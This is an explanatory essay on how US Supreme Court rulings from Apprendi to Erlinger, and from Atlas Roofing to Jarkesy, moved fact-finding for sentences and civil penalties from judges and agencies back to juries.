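# How US courts returned fact-finding to juries from sentencing guidelines and agency tribunals, and what followed

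## Who decided the facts before the rulings

Between 2000 and 2026, the US Supreme Court decided a series of cases about who must find the facts on which a punishment depends. In criminal law, beginning with *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), *Blakely v. Washington* (2004) and *United States v. Booker* (2005), it shifted the finding of certain facts from sentencing judges to juries. In civil law, the Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, could not fine people for fraud in its own hearings, which have no jury. In June 2026, it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's penalty procedure, under which orders are not binding until a jury trial has been available. These cases also bear on a newer demand that people keep the right to have a human decide their case where an AI system could do it.

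Fact-finding means deciding what happened, such as whether a robber had a gun, how much cocaine was sold, or whether a fund manager lied about his auditor. It doesn't include deciding what the law is or what sentence would be wise.

Two amendments to the US Constitution assign fact-finding to juries in some cases. The Sixth covers crime and promises the accused a "speedy and public trial, by an impartial jury". The Seventh covers civil suits and preserves jury trial in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars. The meaning of "Suits at common law" has been much disputed. In the eighteenth century, courts of law generally sat with juries and typically awarded money, while admiralty courts and courts of equity, which could order someone to carry out a contract, sat without them. The Supreme Court reads the phrase to cover the kind of case that courts of law heard and to leave out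 equity and admiralty. Americans had reason to want the right in writing because Britain had steered colonial cases into juryless courts, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Jarkesy*, and the signers of the Declaration of Independence listed this among their grievances.

How sure a fact-finder must be depends on the kind of case. To convict, a jury must find every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. An element is a fact the prosecution must prove to get a conviction, such as the taking of property in a robbery. Most civil cases use a lower standard, the preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that a fact be more likely true than not. A juror who thinks it 70 per cent likely that the defendant carried a gun should find that fact proved in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial.

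A guilty verdict establishes only that the prosecution proved the elements of the crime. When a defendant pleads guilty, his admissions take the verdict's place. A judge usually then sets the sentence, and may take into account facts the jury never considered, which lawyers call sentencing factors. Traditionally the judge found these facts on the preponderance standard and without the ordinary rules of evidence. The legislature determined whether a fact was an element or a sentencing factor by how it wrote the statute. It could make armed robbery a separate crime, which required the jury to find that the robber had a gun, or it could write one robbery statute with a wide range of penalties and let the judge decide whether there was a gun.

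### From open discretion to guidelines

For almost a century, federal judges sentenced with little law to guide them. Congress set a maximum for each crime, and the judge could choose nearly any sentence below it, often including probation. Appeals courts rarely changed the sentence, but parole officials later decided how much of it the prisoner would serve. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court traced this system to a belief in rehabilitation, under which judges and parole officials needed latitude to assess how far each offender could reform. Prisoners usually became eligible for parole after a third of their sentence or ten years, whichever was shorter, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *United States Sentencing Guidelines and the Supreme Court*.

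Judges regularly found facts under this system. They read reports, listened to victims, and formed a view of how much cocaine was involved and who had been in charge. But no rule tied these findings to a specific number of months, and a judge could impose the maximum sentence without making any particular finding.

Complaints about sentencing disparity ended the system. The Senate report behind the federal reform objected that judges gave "an unjustifiably wide range of sentences" to people with similar records who had committed similar crimes. It also objected that nobody could tell at sentencing how long a prisoner would serve. Congress itself had caused some of the disparity. A House committee had counted 12 federal statutes on criminal restraint with 9 different maximum penalties.

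Washington State acted before Congress did, with its Sentencing Reform Act of 1981. The state's code sorted felonies into three classes, and a class B felony could bring anything from no prison to ten years. The Act kept that maximum but set a much narrower "standard range" within it for each combination of offence and criminal record. Second-degree kidnapping by someone with a modest record carried 13 to 17 months, and a firearm added 36, for a range of 49 to 53 months. A judge could exceed the range only for "substantial and compelling reasons", had to base them on facts that the range did not already count, and had to put the findings in writing. The statute listed deliberate cruelty in a domestic-violence case as one such reason.

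Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Blakely* decision, argued that the Act had worked. Citing a 2001 review by Boerner and Lieb, she wrote that racial disparity in Washington's sentences had fallen substantially over twenty years. She wrote that the remaining unjustified disparity occurred where judges had kept unreviewable discretion, such as in the lenient alternatives open to first-time offenders. She called the improvement "directly traceable" to the guidelines. That is probably too strong, because the comparison covers one state over two decades in which much else changed, though the pattern fits her argument.

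In 1984 Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which abolished parole for future crimes, so that prisoners would serve the sentence the judge announced, less a reduction for good behaviour. The Act let both sides appeal the sentence. It also created the United States Sentencing Commission to write sentencing guidelines, which are rules that turn facts about the offence and the offender into a range of months. The President appoints the Commission's seven voting members, at least three of whom initially had to be federal judges. Judges had to sentence within the range unless they found a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Senate Judiciary Committee had rejected a proposal for guidelines that would only advise judges.

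The guidelines soon came before the Supreme Court. John Mistretta had pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute cocaine and received 18 months. He argued that Congress had given away its power to legislate and had blurred the separation of powers by putting judges on the Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines. He lost by eight votes to one. Congress may delegate if it gives the delegate an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Justice Harry Blackmun thought it had done far more than that. It had named the purposes of punishment, listed seven factors for grading offences and eleven for grading offenders, and forbidden the Commission to consider race, sex, national origin, creed or socioeconomic status. He considered setting penalties for hundreds of crimes especially suitable work for experts.

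Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He argued that other agencies make rules while executing the law, and courts make rules while judging cases, but the Sentencing Commission neither executed the law nor judged cases. It only made law, which made it "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". He expected Congress to be tempted to create more such bodies, perhaps a panel of doctors to settle political disputes over life support. Both Supreme Court opinions addressed who may write the rules. Mistretta had not argued that a jury should find the facts to which the rules applied, so the case left that question open. Scalia wrote the majority opinion in *Blakely* fifteen years later.

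### How a judge arrived at a federal range

The first federal sentencing guidelines, which were mandatory, took effect on November 1, 1987. The calculation has two parts, one for the crime and one for the defendant's criminal record.

1. The judge looked up the base offence level for the type of crime, on a scale that runs to 43, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *An Overview of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* explains.
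2. The judge added or subtracted levels for the circumstances. Some of these belong to particular crimes, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) counted 298 of them when it set about pruning the list; others, such as obstruction of justice, can apply to any offence.
3. The judge placed the defendant in one of six criminal history categories, from I, which takes in many first-time offenders, to VI.
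4. The judge read off the range, in months, where the level and the category met.

A corner of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's table, with three of the levels and three of the six history categories, shows how it works:

| Offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30–37 | 37–46 | 63–78 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| 21 | 37–46 | 46–57 | 77–96 |

The cells are narrow because Congress required that the top of a range ordinarily exceed the bottom by no more than 25 per cent or six months, whichever was greater.

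For example, a defendant at offense level 19 in criminal history category I faced a range of 30 to 37 months. If the judge found, without a jury, that he had obstructed justice during the proceedings, the guidelines added two levels and the range rose to 37 to 46 months. The finding changed 37 months from the ordinary maximum to the ordinary minimum.

In practice, a probation officer drafted the guideline calculation in a report to the court, the prosecution and defence could dispute any part of it, and the judge resolved their disputes. In 1991 the Commission advised judges to resolve them by a preponderance of the evidence.

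Sentences depended heavily on what the guidelines call relevant conduct. The Commission had considered whether to sentence people only for the crime of conviction or for everything they had actually done. Its example was a bank robber who uses a gun, frightens bystanders, takes $50,000, injures a teller and wrecks property as he drives away. A sentence based only on the elements of the offence would miss some of that harm. The Commission's rules started from the offence of conviction and added related misconduct, whether or not the prosecutor had charged it. The judge decided what that misconduct was, and could therefore raise the sentencing range well above the one set by the conviction alone. The limit was the maximum in the criminal statute, which was often much higher.

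In two decisions in the late 1990s, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court let judges base sentences on facts that juries had not found. In *United States v. Watts* (1997), it let a judge sentencing a defendant on one count consider conduct underlying another count on which the jury had found him not guilty. The Court reasoned that the judge was not punishing the other crime, only considering how the defendant committed the one he was convicted of. There is a logic to this, since an acquittal shows only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, and a judge may share that doubt and still think the fact more likely than not. But to a defendant it must have seemed that the acquittal had been ignored. Acquitted conduct still counted towards the guideline range after the rulings of the 2000s, until a change described in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2024 Amendments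 in Brief* (2024) took effect in November 2024. In *Edwards v. United States* (1998), the trial judge had told the jury to convict if a drug conspiracy involved either powder cocaine or crack, which carried heavier penalties, so nobody knew which the jury had found. The Court said this did not matter, because the sentences were below the maximum even for powder, and the judge could decide which drugs were involved.

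### Agencies that try their own cases

Federal agencies had taken fact-finding further from the jury than sentencing judges had, because an agency hearing involves no jury verdict at all. The clearest example is the SEC, whose Division of Enforcement prosecutes cases. The five commissioners may hear a case themselves or assign it to an administrative law judge, who is an agency official. The administrative law judge finds the facts and decides what evidence to admit, including hearsay that a federal court would exclude. The commissioners can then choose whether to review the decision.

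A party that loses before the agency can then go to a federal appeals court, but the court does not decide the facts anew. It must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judges would have found the opposite. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could have reached the same finding on that record.

In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court considered whether the Seventh Amendment allows an agency to impose a civil penalty this way. A civil penalty is money paid to the government as punishment outside criminal proceedings. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had put new safety duties on employers. Labor Department inspectors cited one company over the unsupported sides of a trench and another, Atlas, over the cover of a roof opening. A worker had died at each site. The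 companies contested the citations before administrative law judges and lost, with penalties of $5,000 for the trench and $600 for the roof. The judges belonged to a separate review commission, so the prosecutor and tribunal were more separate than at the SEC. But on appeal, the commission's findings stood if substantial evidence supported them. If an employer refused to pay, the government could sue to collect, and the court could not retry the violation or the penalty, so the government could take the money without a jury hearing the facts.

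The companies argued that a government suit for a money penalty is a classic suit at common law. Justice Byron White, writing for every justice who took part, answered that the right to a jury depends partly on the forum. When Congress creates new "public rights", which the government enforces in its own name under a valid statute, it may send the disputes to an agency even if they would require a jury in federal court. The Seventh Amendment, he wrote, "took the existing legal order as it found it", and in that order equity, admiralty and military courts had always found facts without juries. He added that Congress need not "choke the already crowded federal courts" with new kinds of litigation.

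The companies' best argument was that on this view Congress could abolish the civil jury by sending everything to agencies. White replied that private disputes over injuries, contracts and property were safe because they do not involve public rights. That does little for anyone an agency wants to fine, since the government is a party to every such case. The companies also tried to confine the older precedents to taxation, customs and immigration, where the government's power is strongest, but White found no such limit in them. He left open whether Congress could bar all judicial review.

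The penalties in *Atlas Roofing* were small. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, let the SEC seek much larger ones from anyone in its own hearings. Until then, it could impose civil penalties there only on firms and people registered with it, and had to sue everyone else in federal court, where a defendant could ask for a jury. After the act, the SEC could choose either forum, and by the time of *Jarkesy* the penalties were as high as $725,000 per violation.

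In federal sentencing, Congress gave a commission the power to write the rules but not to try defendants. Judges with life tenure found the facts that moved defendants up or down the commission's sentencing table. Congress let the SEC both write rules and decide whether people had broken them. The SEC wrote Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in securities trading. Its staff charged people with breaking the rule, and its commissioners, or the administrative law judges who worked for them, decided whether the charges were true.

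## The sentencing opinions from Apprendi to Erlinger

John Mistretta's challenge in 1989 concerned who could write the sentencing rules. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court turned to who must find the facts on which a sentence depends. Charles Apprendi had fired shots into the home of a Black family in New Jersey and pleaded guilty to several crimes, including possessing a gun for an unlawful purpose. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion for the Court explained that this offence carried 5 to 10 years, but a separate hate-crime law let the judge impose up to 20 if he found that the offender had meant to intimidate someone because of race. The judge found the racial motive more likely than not and imposed 12 years.

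The Court held the sentence unconstitutional by five votes to four. Under the resulting *Apprendi* rule, the prosecution must prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the maximum sentence, unless the defendant admits it. New Jersey had labelled racial motive a sentencing factor. Stevens thought the label irrelevant because the inquiry "is one not of form, but of effect", and the finding exposed Apprendi to ten more years in prison.

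Most courts assumed that the rule did not apply to sentencing guidelines. They took "maximum" to mean the higher figure in the criminal statute. Justice O'Connor listed their decisions in her dissent from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Blakely* four years later. All twelve federal appeals courts that hear ordinary criminal cases had refused to apply *Apprendi* to guidelines, and only the Kansas Supreme Court had used it to strike down a guidelines sentence.

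### Blakely's ninety months

In 1998 Ralph Blakely abducted his estranged wife, Yolanda, from their orchard home in Washington State. He bound her with duct tape and forced her at knifepoint into a wooden box in the bed of his pickup truck, while begging her to drop their divorce suit. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree kidnapping but accepted a guilty plea to second-degree kidnapping with a firearm, which carried a standard sentencing range of 49 to 53 months. He admitted the elements of that crime and the domestic violence and firearm allegations, but no other relevant facts.

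The prosecution recommended a sentence within the range. After hearing Yolanda describe what had happened, the judge imposed 90 months because he found that Blakely had acted with "deliberate cruelty". When Blakely objected, the judge held a three-day hearing without a jury. He heard from Blakely, Yolanda, their 13-year-old son, a police officer and medical experts, issued 32 findings of fact, and kept the sentence at 90 months. This was careful work by the standards of sentencing hearings, so carelessness would have been a weak ground for objecting to judicial fact-finding in *Blakely*.

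Justice Scalia, writing for the same five justices who had decided *Apprendi*, had a different objection. His argument goes like this:

1. A jury must find every fact that the law makes essential to the punishment.
2. A fact is essential to a punishment if the judge could not lawfully impose that punishment without it, whatever the legislature calls the fact.
3. The maximum that matters is therefore the most a judge may impose on the facts in the jury's verdict or the defendant's plea, with no further findings.
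4. On the facts Blakely admitted, that maximum was 53 months.

Scalia took the first premise from two old treatises, by William Blackstone and Joel Bishop. Whether it describes founding-era practice is a separate dispute. Washington's lawyers mainly disputed the third premise, arguing that the true maximum was the ten-year limit for class B felonies, well above 90 months. Scalia answered that if the judge had imposed 90 months on the plea alone, an appeals court would have reversed him, because the plea gave him no valid ground for exceeding the range. By Washington's reasoning, the maximum in Apprendi would have been twenty years, since the judge there could also have imposed that sentence after making a finding.

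The state also pointed out that its list of aggravating facts was only illustrative, so no particular fact was essential. That distinction seems weak, because the judge still has to find some aggravating fact that the verdict alone doesn't supply.

Scalia then considered two ways to read the jury right if *Apprendi* were wrong. Under the first, a jury need find only the facts that the legislature chooses to call elements, so a state could let a judge sentence a man for murder when the jury had convicted him only of an illegal lane change while fleeing the killing. Under the second, legislatures may leave facts to judges provided they do not go "too far". The Court had once expressed this limit by warning against a sentencing factor that becomes "a tail which wags the dog" of the offence, and Scalia mocked the metaphor in a footnote about the proportions of various dog breeds.

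No legislature was proposing to have murders tried as traffic offences, and O'Connor thought voters would stop one that did. Scalia doubted this because judicial fact-finding is convenient for governments, so political pressure would probably favour more of it. His better evidence came from Washington's own cases. The state's supreme court had upheld a 15-year sentence where the standard maximum was one year, and a four-year sentence where it was three months. Blakely had argued that kidnapping with deliberate cruelty was in substance the first-degree charge he had bargained away. The state appeals court conceded that he might be right but said it made no difference. A test that allows all of this sets few limits, and it is hard to name a principle that would have led a judge applying it to draw the line elsewhere.

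O'Connor replied that she would still prefer a case-by-case inquiry to "a rigid rule that destroys everything in its path". She added that if the goal was a simple rule, deferring to the legislature's labels was simpler than Scalia's rule. Both points are fair, but neither approach gives the jury a protected role. Her more serious objection concerned the sentencing system that the guidelines had replaced.

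### Open discretion and the right to a lesser sentence

Before Washington's 1981 sentencing reform, a judge could have given a kidnapper like Blakely ten years for his cruelty, or for anything else the judge believed about the crime, without a jury finding. All nine justices accepted that this was constitutional. After the reform, judges still considered the same sorts of facts, such as the quantity of drugs or the risk of injury, but had to justify any sentence above the standard range. O'Connor could not see how a legislature violated the jury right merely by limiting what judges did with facts they were already free to use.

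*Williams v. New York* (1949) strongly supports her argument. A jury convicted Samuel Williams of murder and recommended life imprisonment. The judge sentenced him to death instead, partly because he had reportedly committed about thirty burglaries, none of which had led to a conviction. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In *Blakely*, Scalia distinguished that decision because the judge in *Williams* could have chosen death "giving no reason at all", whereas Blakely's judge needed a reason. This distinction seems perverse at first, since a judge who must explain himself seems less of a threat.

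Scalia answered with an example about burglary. If a law lets judges sentence burglars to anywhere from 10 to 40 years, every burglar knows that he risks 40. If the law instead sets a sentence of 10 years and adds 30 for using a gun, an unarmed burglar has a legal right to no more than 10. That right depends on whether he used a gun, so a jury must decide whether he did. Scalia argued that the Sixth Amendment reserves a power to juries, and that judges infringe it only when they decide facts that determine what the law entitles a defendant to.

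Scalia's distinction is coherent, and it explains why a law that restrains judges can create a jury right where a looser law creates none. Two unarmed burglars might each get 40 years from a judge who wrongly believes the burglar had a gun. The one sentenced under the discretionary law has lost nothing he was legally entitled to. The other was sentenced under the gun law, which entitled him to no more than ten years unless he carried a gun, so the judge's mistake deprived him of a legal right. Similarly, a state need not give its employees job security, but if it does, it must give them a hearing before it fires them.

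The reply is much less successful, though, as an account of how much control juries have over punishment. Both burglars serve an extra thirty years because one official got a fact wrong. The one sentenced under the discretionary law is worse off, because the judge needed no particular standard of proof and may not have had to mention the gun. A legislature that wants judges to decide about guns can adopt that law. It could also set the penalty for burglary at forty years and let the judge reduce it to ten for unarmed burglars, because the *Apprendi* rule does not stop judges from finding facts that lower a sentence.

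Stevens had seen this difficulty in *Apprendi*. He answered that democratic pressure would discourage legislatures from exposing every offender to a maximum they thought suitable only for the worst. O'Connor relied on a very similar political check, which Scalia dismissed, so each side trusted voters to prevent the abuse its own rule permitted. Scalia predicted that legislatures would keep their guidelines and add juries, as Kansas had, but this is a claim about politics that the constitutional argument cannot guarantee.

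The real problem in Blakely's case was that he could not make the state prove the extra fact to anyone other than the judge, not that he lacked warning. Scalia complained of defendants whose maximum sentence "balloon[ed]" without warning after the verdict, which did happen under federal drug law, but O'Connor noted that Blakely had learned of the ten-year limit from the charging document, the plea agreement and the plea hearing.

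O'Connor also raised practical problems. She argued that some facts emerge only during the trial, too late to include in the charge, such as that a drug dealer sold mainly to children or that a defendant obstructed the proceedings. Other facts, such as earlier misconduct, might turn a jury against a defendant before it had decided his guilt, so the state would have to pay for a separate sentencing trial. Scalia did not deny that juries are inconvenient. He asked why obstructing a trial by lying should add to the sentence for another crime when the law had treated perjury as a separate crime for centuries.

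Scalia also wrote that the decision could not depend on whether juries made criminal justice more or less fair or efficient, and he allowed that one could argue for leaving it all to professionals, as many countries do. But he thought that before the state took three more years of a man's liberty, it should have to convince his neighbours "rather than a lone employee of the State". The right belongs to the defendant, who can give it up by admitting the fact or agreeing to let a judge find it. In Scalia's view, the amendment guarantees the option of a jury trial but does not require any particular number of trials.

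### How far the rule reaches

The Court's later cases extended the rule to other punishments. *Ring v. Arizona* (2002) and *Hurst v. Florida* (2016) concerned death sentences, *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) concerned fines, and *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) concerned mandatory minimums. *United States v. Haymond* (2019) concerned people sent back to prison after release, and *Erlinger v. United States* (2024) concerned repeat offenders. *Booker* (2005) applied the rule to the federal guidelines, but its remedy was to make them advisory. In each case in the table below, a judge had found the fact listed in the second column.

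| Case | Fact found by the judge | Range without the finding | Range with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apprendi* | Racial motive | 5 to 10 years | Up to 20 years |
| *Ring* | An aggravating factor in a murder | Up to life in prison | Death available |
| *Blakely* | Deliberate cruelty | 49 to 53 months | Up to 10 years |
| *Southern Union* | Days of illegal mercury storage | Fine up to $50,000 | Fine up to $38.1 million |
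| *Alleyne* | Brandishing a gun | 5 years to life | 7 years to life |
| *Hurst* | An aggravating factor in a murder | Up to life in prison | Death available |
| *Haymond* | Possessing illegal images after release | Up to 2 more years | 5 more years to life |
| *Erlinger* | Burglaries on separate occasions | Up to 10 years | 15 years to life |

The rule is strongest in death penalty cases. Since the 1970s the Court has barred states from leaving the choice of death to open discretion and has required them to narrow the class of murderers eligible for it, so a state cannot respond to *Ring* by giving judges a wider range, as it can to *Blakely*. In *Hurst*, the Court also rejected Florida's system, in which the jury heard the evidence and recommended a sentence but the judge made the findings that the law required for death. The Court held that the jury had to make those findings, not just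 recommend a sentence. Even in capital cases, the jury's protected role is limited to facts, and the Court said in *McKinney v. Arizona* (2020) that the Constitution does not require a jury to weigh the aggravating facts against the mitigating ones or to choose the sentence.

*Alleyne* is harder to reconcile with Scalia's reply to O'Connor. The jury's verdict exposed Allen Alleyne to anything from five years to life for carrying a gun in connection with a robbery. The judge found that someone had brandished the gun, which raised the minimum to seven years, and sentenced him to seven. But the judge could have imposed seven years on the verdict alone, so Alleyne never had a legal right to less. Scalia joined a dissent that made this point. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the minimum is part of the punishment the law attaches to a crime, and that raising it makes the punishment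 harsher, just as raising the maximum does.

Scalia's dissenting vote fits better with what he had written in *Blakely*, but Thomas was right about how findings that raise a minimum sentence affect defendants. Paul Erlinger's first sentencing judge thought five years would be fair but said he had no power to give less than fifteen. Still, *Alleyne* gives defendants less protection than it might appear to. A judge resentencing Alleyne could lawfully choose seven years because of the brandishing, as long as he did not treat that term as required by law.

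The rule becomes uncertain once a prisoner has left prison. Federal offenders often then serve a period of supervised release, and a judge can send them back after finding by a preponderance of the evidence that they broke its conditions. Andre Haymond faced at least five more years after a judge found that he had possessed child sexual abuse images. Justice Neil Gorsuch and three others thought that *Apprendi* and *Alleyne* plainly required a jury. Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that this provision worked like punishment for a new crime, so judges continued to decide ordinary revocation cases.

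In March 2026 the Court declined to revisit the matter in *Jaron Burnett v. United States*, and Gorsuch (2026) dissented from the refusal to hear the case. Burnett had pleaded guilty to a crime with a 120-month maximum and received 105 months in prison and 15 years of supervised release. More than six years after he left prison, the government charged him with violating the terms of his release. Returning to prison for more than 15 months would take his total prison time past the maximum for his crime.

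Judges also still find the facts that determine restitution, the money a court orders an offender to pay victims. Several appeals courts have reasoned that restitution has no statutory maximum, so a judge's findings cannot raise an award above one. Gorsuch disagreed in *Hester v. United States* (2019), another dissent from a refusal to hear a case. He argued that the maximum under *Blakely* is what a judge may impose without further findings, which for restitution is usually zero because a judge usually has to find the victim's loss before awarding anything. His argument seems right if one accepts *Blakely*'s definition. The Court again declined to take up the question in February 2025, in *Jackson Jacob v. United States*, where Gorsuch (2025) wrote that he had "doubts" about restitution orders based on a judge's own findings.

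In January 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Ellingburg v. United States* that restitution under the main federal statute is criminal punishment. The ruling strengthens the argument for a jury because it makes it difficult to defend judicial fact-finding by saying that restitution only compensates victims. It doesn't settle the question, however, because the case concerned the constitutional ban on increasing punishment after the crime, and the government still relies on the absence of a statutory maximum when it opposes jury claims. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would go further and apply the ban to "any coercive penalty for a public wrong", including many that legislatures call civil, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Holds That Restitution Is a Criminal Penalty*.

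### Prior convictions and consecutive sentences

The exception for prior convictions comes from *Almendarez-Torres v. United States* (1998), decided two years before *Apprendi*. Hugo Almendarez-Torres had returned to the United States illegally after being deported, a crime that normally carried up to two years in prison. A previous conviction for an aggravated felony raised the maximum to twenty. The Court let the judge find that conviction, reasoning that repeat offending was perhaps the most traditional ground for a longer sentence and that jurors who heard about old crimes might hold them against the defendant.

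This is hard to defend under the logic of *Apprendi*, decided two years later, because eighteen extra years depended on a fact that no jury had found. The majority in *Apprendi* conceded that the earlier decision was arguably wrong but left it in place because Apprendi had not challenged it. A narrow version of the exception has some merit. An earlier court has already established the conviction, by a verdict beyond reasonable doubt or by a plea, so a judge who notes it is repeating a finding that the defendant had a chance to contest. That reasoning covers the crime and its elements, but not everything else in the old court file.

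Erlinger's case depended on that difference. He pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which carried up to 10 years. The Armed Career Criminal Act raises the penalty to between 15 years and life for someone with three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes "committed on occasions different from one another". After appeals court rulings disqualified two of the convictions behind his first 15-year sentence, prosecutors turned to burglaries he had committed at 18, about 26 years before the gun charge. Within days he had broken into a pizza shop, a sporting goods store and two restaurants. Erlinger said this was one criminal episode and asked for a jury. The judge refused, found that the burglaries took place on separate occasions, and gave him 15 years again, while calling the sentence "excessive".

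By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with Erlinger, so the justices had to appoint a lawyer to defend the sentence. Whether crimes share an occasion depends on how close they were in time and place and whether they had a common purpose. Gorsuch, writing for six justices, held that a judge may establish only what crime a defendant was convicted of and what its elements were. A judge may look up the date of a burglary to work out which version of the burglary law applied, but may not use the date to decide whether the burglary was separate from another one.

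Old court records can be wrong about details that didn't matter at the time. A defendant pleading guilty to burglary has no reason to correct the date if any date that week would make him equally guilty. Decades later, the mistake could add ten years to his sentence for a new crime. Gorsuch accepted that it would often be obvious whether past offenses occurred on separate occasions, but said that there was "no efficiency exception" to the jury right.

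Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought that juries should find facts about the present crime and judges should find facts about past ones. *Almendarez-Torres* itself had required a judge to find that the deportation came after the conviction, which is a fact about timing. He also thought that the ruling would make no difference to Erlinger, because an appeals court can leave a sentence alone if it is sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the missing jury finding would not have changed it. The three burglaries the government relied on took place at different businesses on April 4, 8 and 11, 1991. Chief Justice John Roberts, who was in the majority, agreed that the lower court should consider this point. A defendant can therefore win the constitutional argument and still serve the same sentence, which is probably the usual result when the burglaries were days apart. But a brief from federal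 defenders, which the Supreme Court cited, reported that one jury had already acquitted a defendant on the question of separate occasions.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson went much further than Kavanaugh, writing that *Apprendi* "was wrongly decided". No other justice joined her in that. More pressure comes from the other direction, to abolish the exception. Thomas, who cast the deciding vote in *Almendarez-Torres*, has called that vote an error since 2000 and repeated in *Erlinger* that the Court should overrule the case. It had not done so by the summer of 2026. In December 2025, the Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, treated the exception as binding. The defendant conceded that it was, but preserved his challenge for the Supreme Court. *Manfredi Diaz-Cuellar v. United States of America* (Itoh, 2026), a petition by a federal public defender in Texas, asked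 the justices in July 2026 to overrule *Almendarez-Torres*.

The other exception concerns people convicted of several crimes at once. An offender serves concurrent sentences together and consecutive sentences one after another, which can mean several times as long in prison. Oregon required concurrent sentences unless the judge found certain facts, such as that the offender had committed the crimes in separate incidents. In *Oregon v. Ice* (2009), the Court voted five to four to let judges keep finding those facts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had been in the majority in both *Apprendi* and *Blakely*, reasoned that juries had historically played no part in deciding how to combine sentences for separate crimes, and that states should be free to regulate a choice they could have left entirely to judges. But that last point is O'Connor's argument from *Blakely*, which Ginsburg had voted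 to reject. Oregon law had given Thomas Ice a right to concurrent sentences unless someone found an additional fact, much as the gun law in Scalia's example gave the unarmed burglar a right to ten years, so Scalia's dissent in *Ice* followed from his own reasoning.

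## Why Booker left most sentencing facts with judges

*Blakely* clearly threatened the federal guidelines, because they also tied a judge's findings to a binding range. Less than seven months later, in *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the *Apprendi* rule to the guidelines but also changed the guidelines so that the rule hardly affected them.

Freddie Booker had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in his duffel bag. A jury convicted him of possessing at least 50 grams with intent to distribute, a crime that carried ten years to life. Given his criminal record, the guidelines set a range of 210 to 262 months. After the trial the judge found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that Booker had obstructed justice and had possessed another 566 grams, which the jury had heard nothing about. Those findings raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him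 to 360 months.

The other defendant, Ducan Fanfan, supplied cocaine to a chain of dealers. His jury found that the conspiracy involved at least 500 grams, which allowed a guidelines sentence of no more than 78 months. The judge found that Fanfan was responsible for 2.5 kilograms of powder and 261.6 grams of crack and had a leading role in the crime, which raised the range to 188 to 235 months. *Blakely* had been decided days earlier, and the judge concluded that it barred him from using those findings. He imposed 78 months, and the government appealed.

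### Two majorities with one justice in common

Stevens, joined by Scalia, Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg, held that the guidelines as written violated the jury right. Breyer, joined by Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy and Ginsburg, wrote the opinion on the remedy. Only Ginsburg joined both opinions, and she wrote nothing to explain why. Four of the five votes for the remedy therefore came from justices who saw no constitutional violation, and the other four justices who had found a violation dissented from the remedy.

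Stevens's part of the decision followed closely from *Blakely*. Judges could depart from the guideline range in unusual cases, but Stevens saw nothing unusual in a "run-of-the-mill drug case" like Booker's, so the most the judge could impose on the verdict alone was 262 months.

The government argued that the rule should not apply to the guidelines because a commission, not a legislature, had written them. Stevens thought this made no difference to a defendant facing years more in prison because of a fact that no jury had found. The government also warned that if juries had to find guideline facts, the Commission would in effect be defining crimes, which is Congress's job. Stevens answered that the Commission's power over sentences was the same whether one called the facts elements or sentencing factors, and that *Mistretta* had already upheld that power.

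Stevens also conceded that using the guidelines "would not implicate the Sixth Amendment" if they only recommended sentences. Breyer based the remedy on this concession. He made the guidelines advisory by striking out the provision that required judges to sentence within the range, along with another that told appeals courts how to enforce that requirement. Judges would still have to consider the range, together with broader aims such as deterrence and just punishment, and appeals courts would ask whether the sentence was unreasonable.

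The dissenters wanted to keep the guidelines binding and have juries find some facts. Under Stevens's proposal, a jury would have to find any fact that raised a sentence above the range supported by its verdict, unless the defendant admitted the fact or agreed to let a judge decide it. Booker's jury would have had to decide one more question, whether the 566 grams had been proved. If the jurors had found that they had, the range would have been 324 to 405 months, and the judge could then have considered the obstruction himself and imposed the same 360 months.

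### What Congress would have chosen

Breyer, who had served on the first Sentencing Commission, asked what Congress would have wanted had it known of the Court's ruling. He concluded that its first choice would have been a Sentencing Reform Act with advisory guidelines, its second no Act, and its last an Act with jury fact-finding added. He gave five reasons.

One of Breyer's arguments came from the text of the Act, which instructs "the court" to consider the circumstances of the crime. He read "the court" to mean the judge without a jury. Stevens thought the words could also cover a judge who sentences on the basis of a jury's findings. Breyer seems right about what Congress expected, but that doesn't show which part of its plan Congress would have given up.

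His second reason was that Congress wanted sentences to reflect what offenders had actually done. He imagined two men with felony records who each threaten a bank teller with a gun, take $50,000 and injure a bystander while escaping. A prosecutor charges one with illegal gun possession and the other with bank robbery. The binding guidelines would ordinarily have led to similar sentences, because the judge would look past the charges. If juries had to find the facts, the sentences would probably differ unless the prosecutor charged those facts. Stevens admitted that his proposal would weaken sentencing based on actual conduct in some cases, but said that Breyer was really objecting to *Apprendi*. He added that the advisory system did not specify how much weight judges should give actual conduct either.

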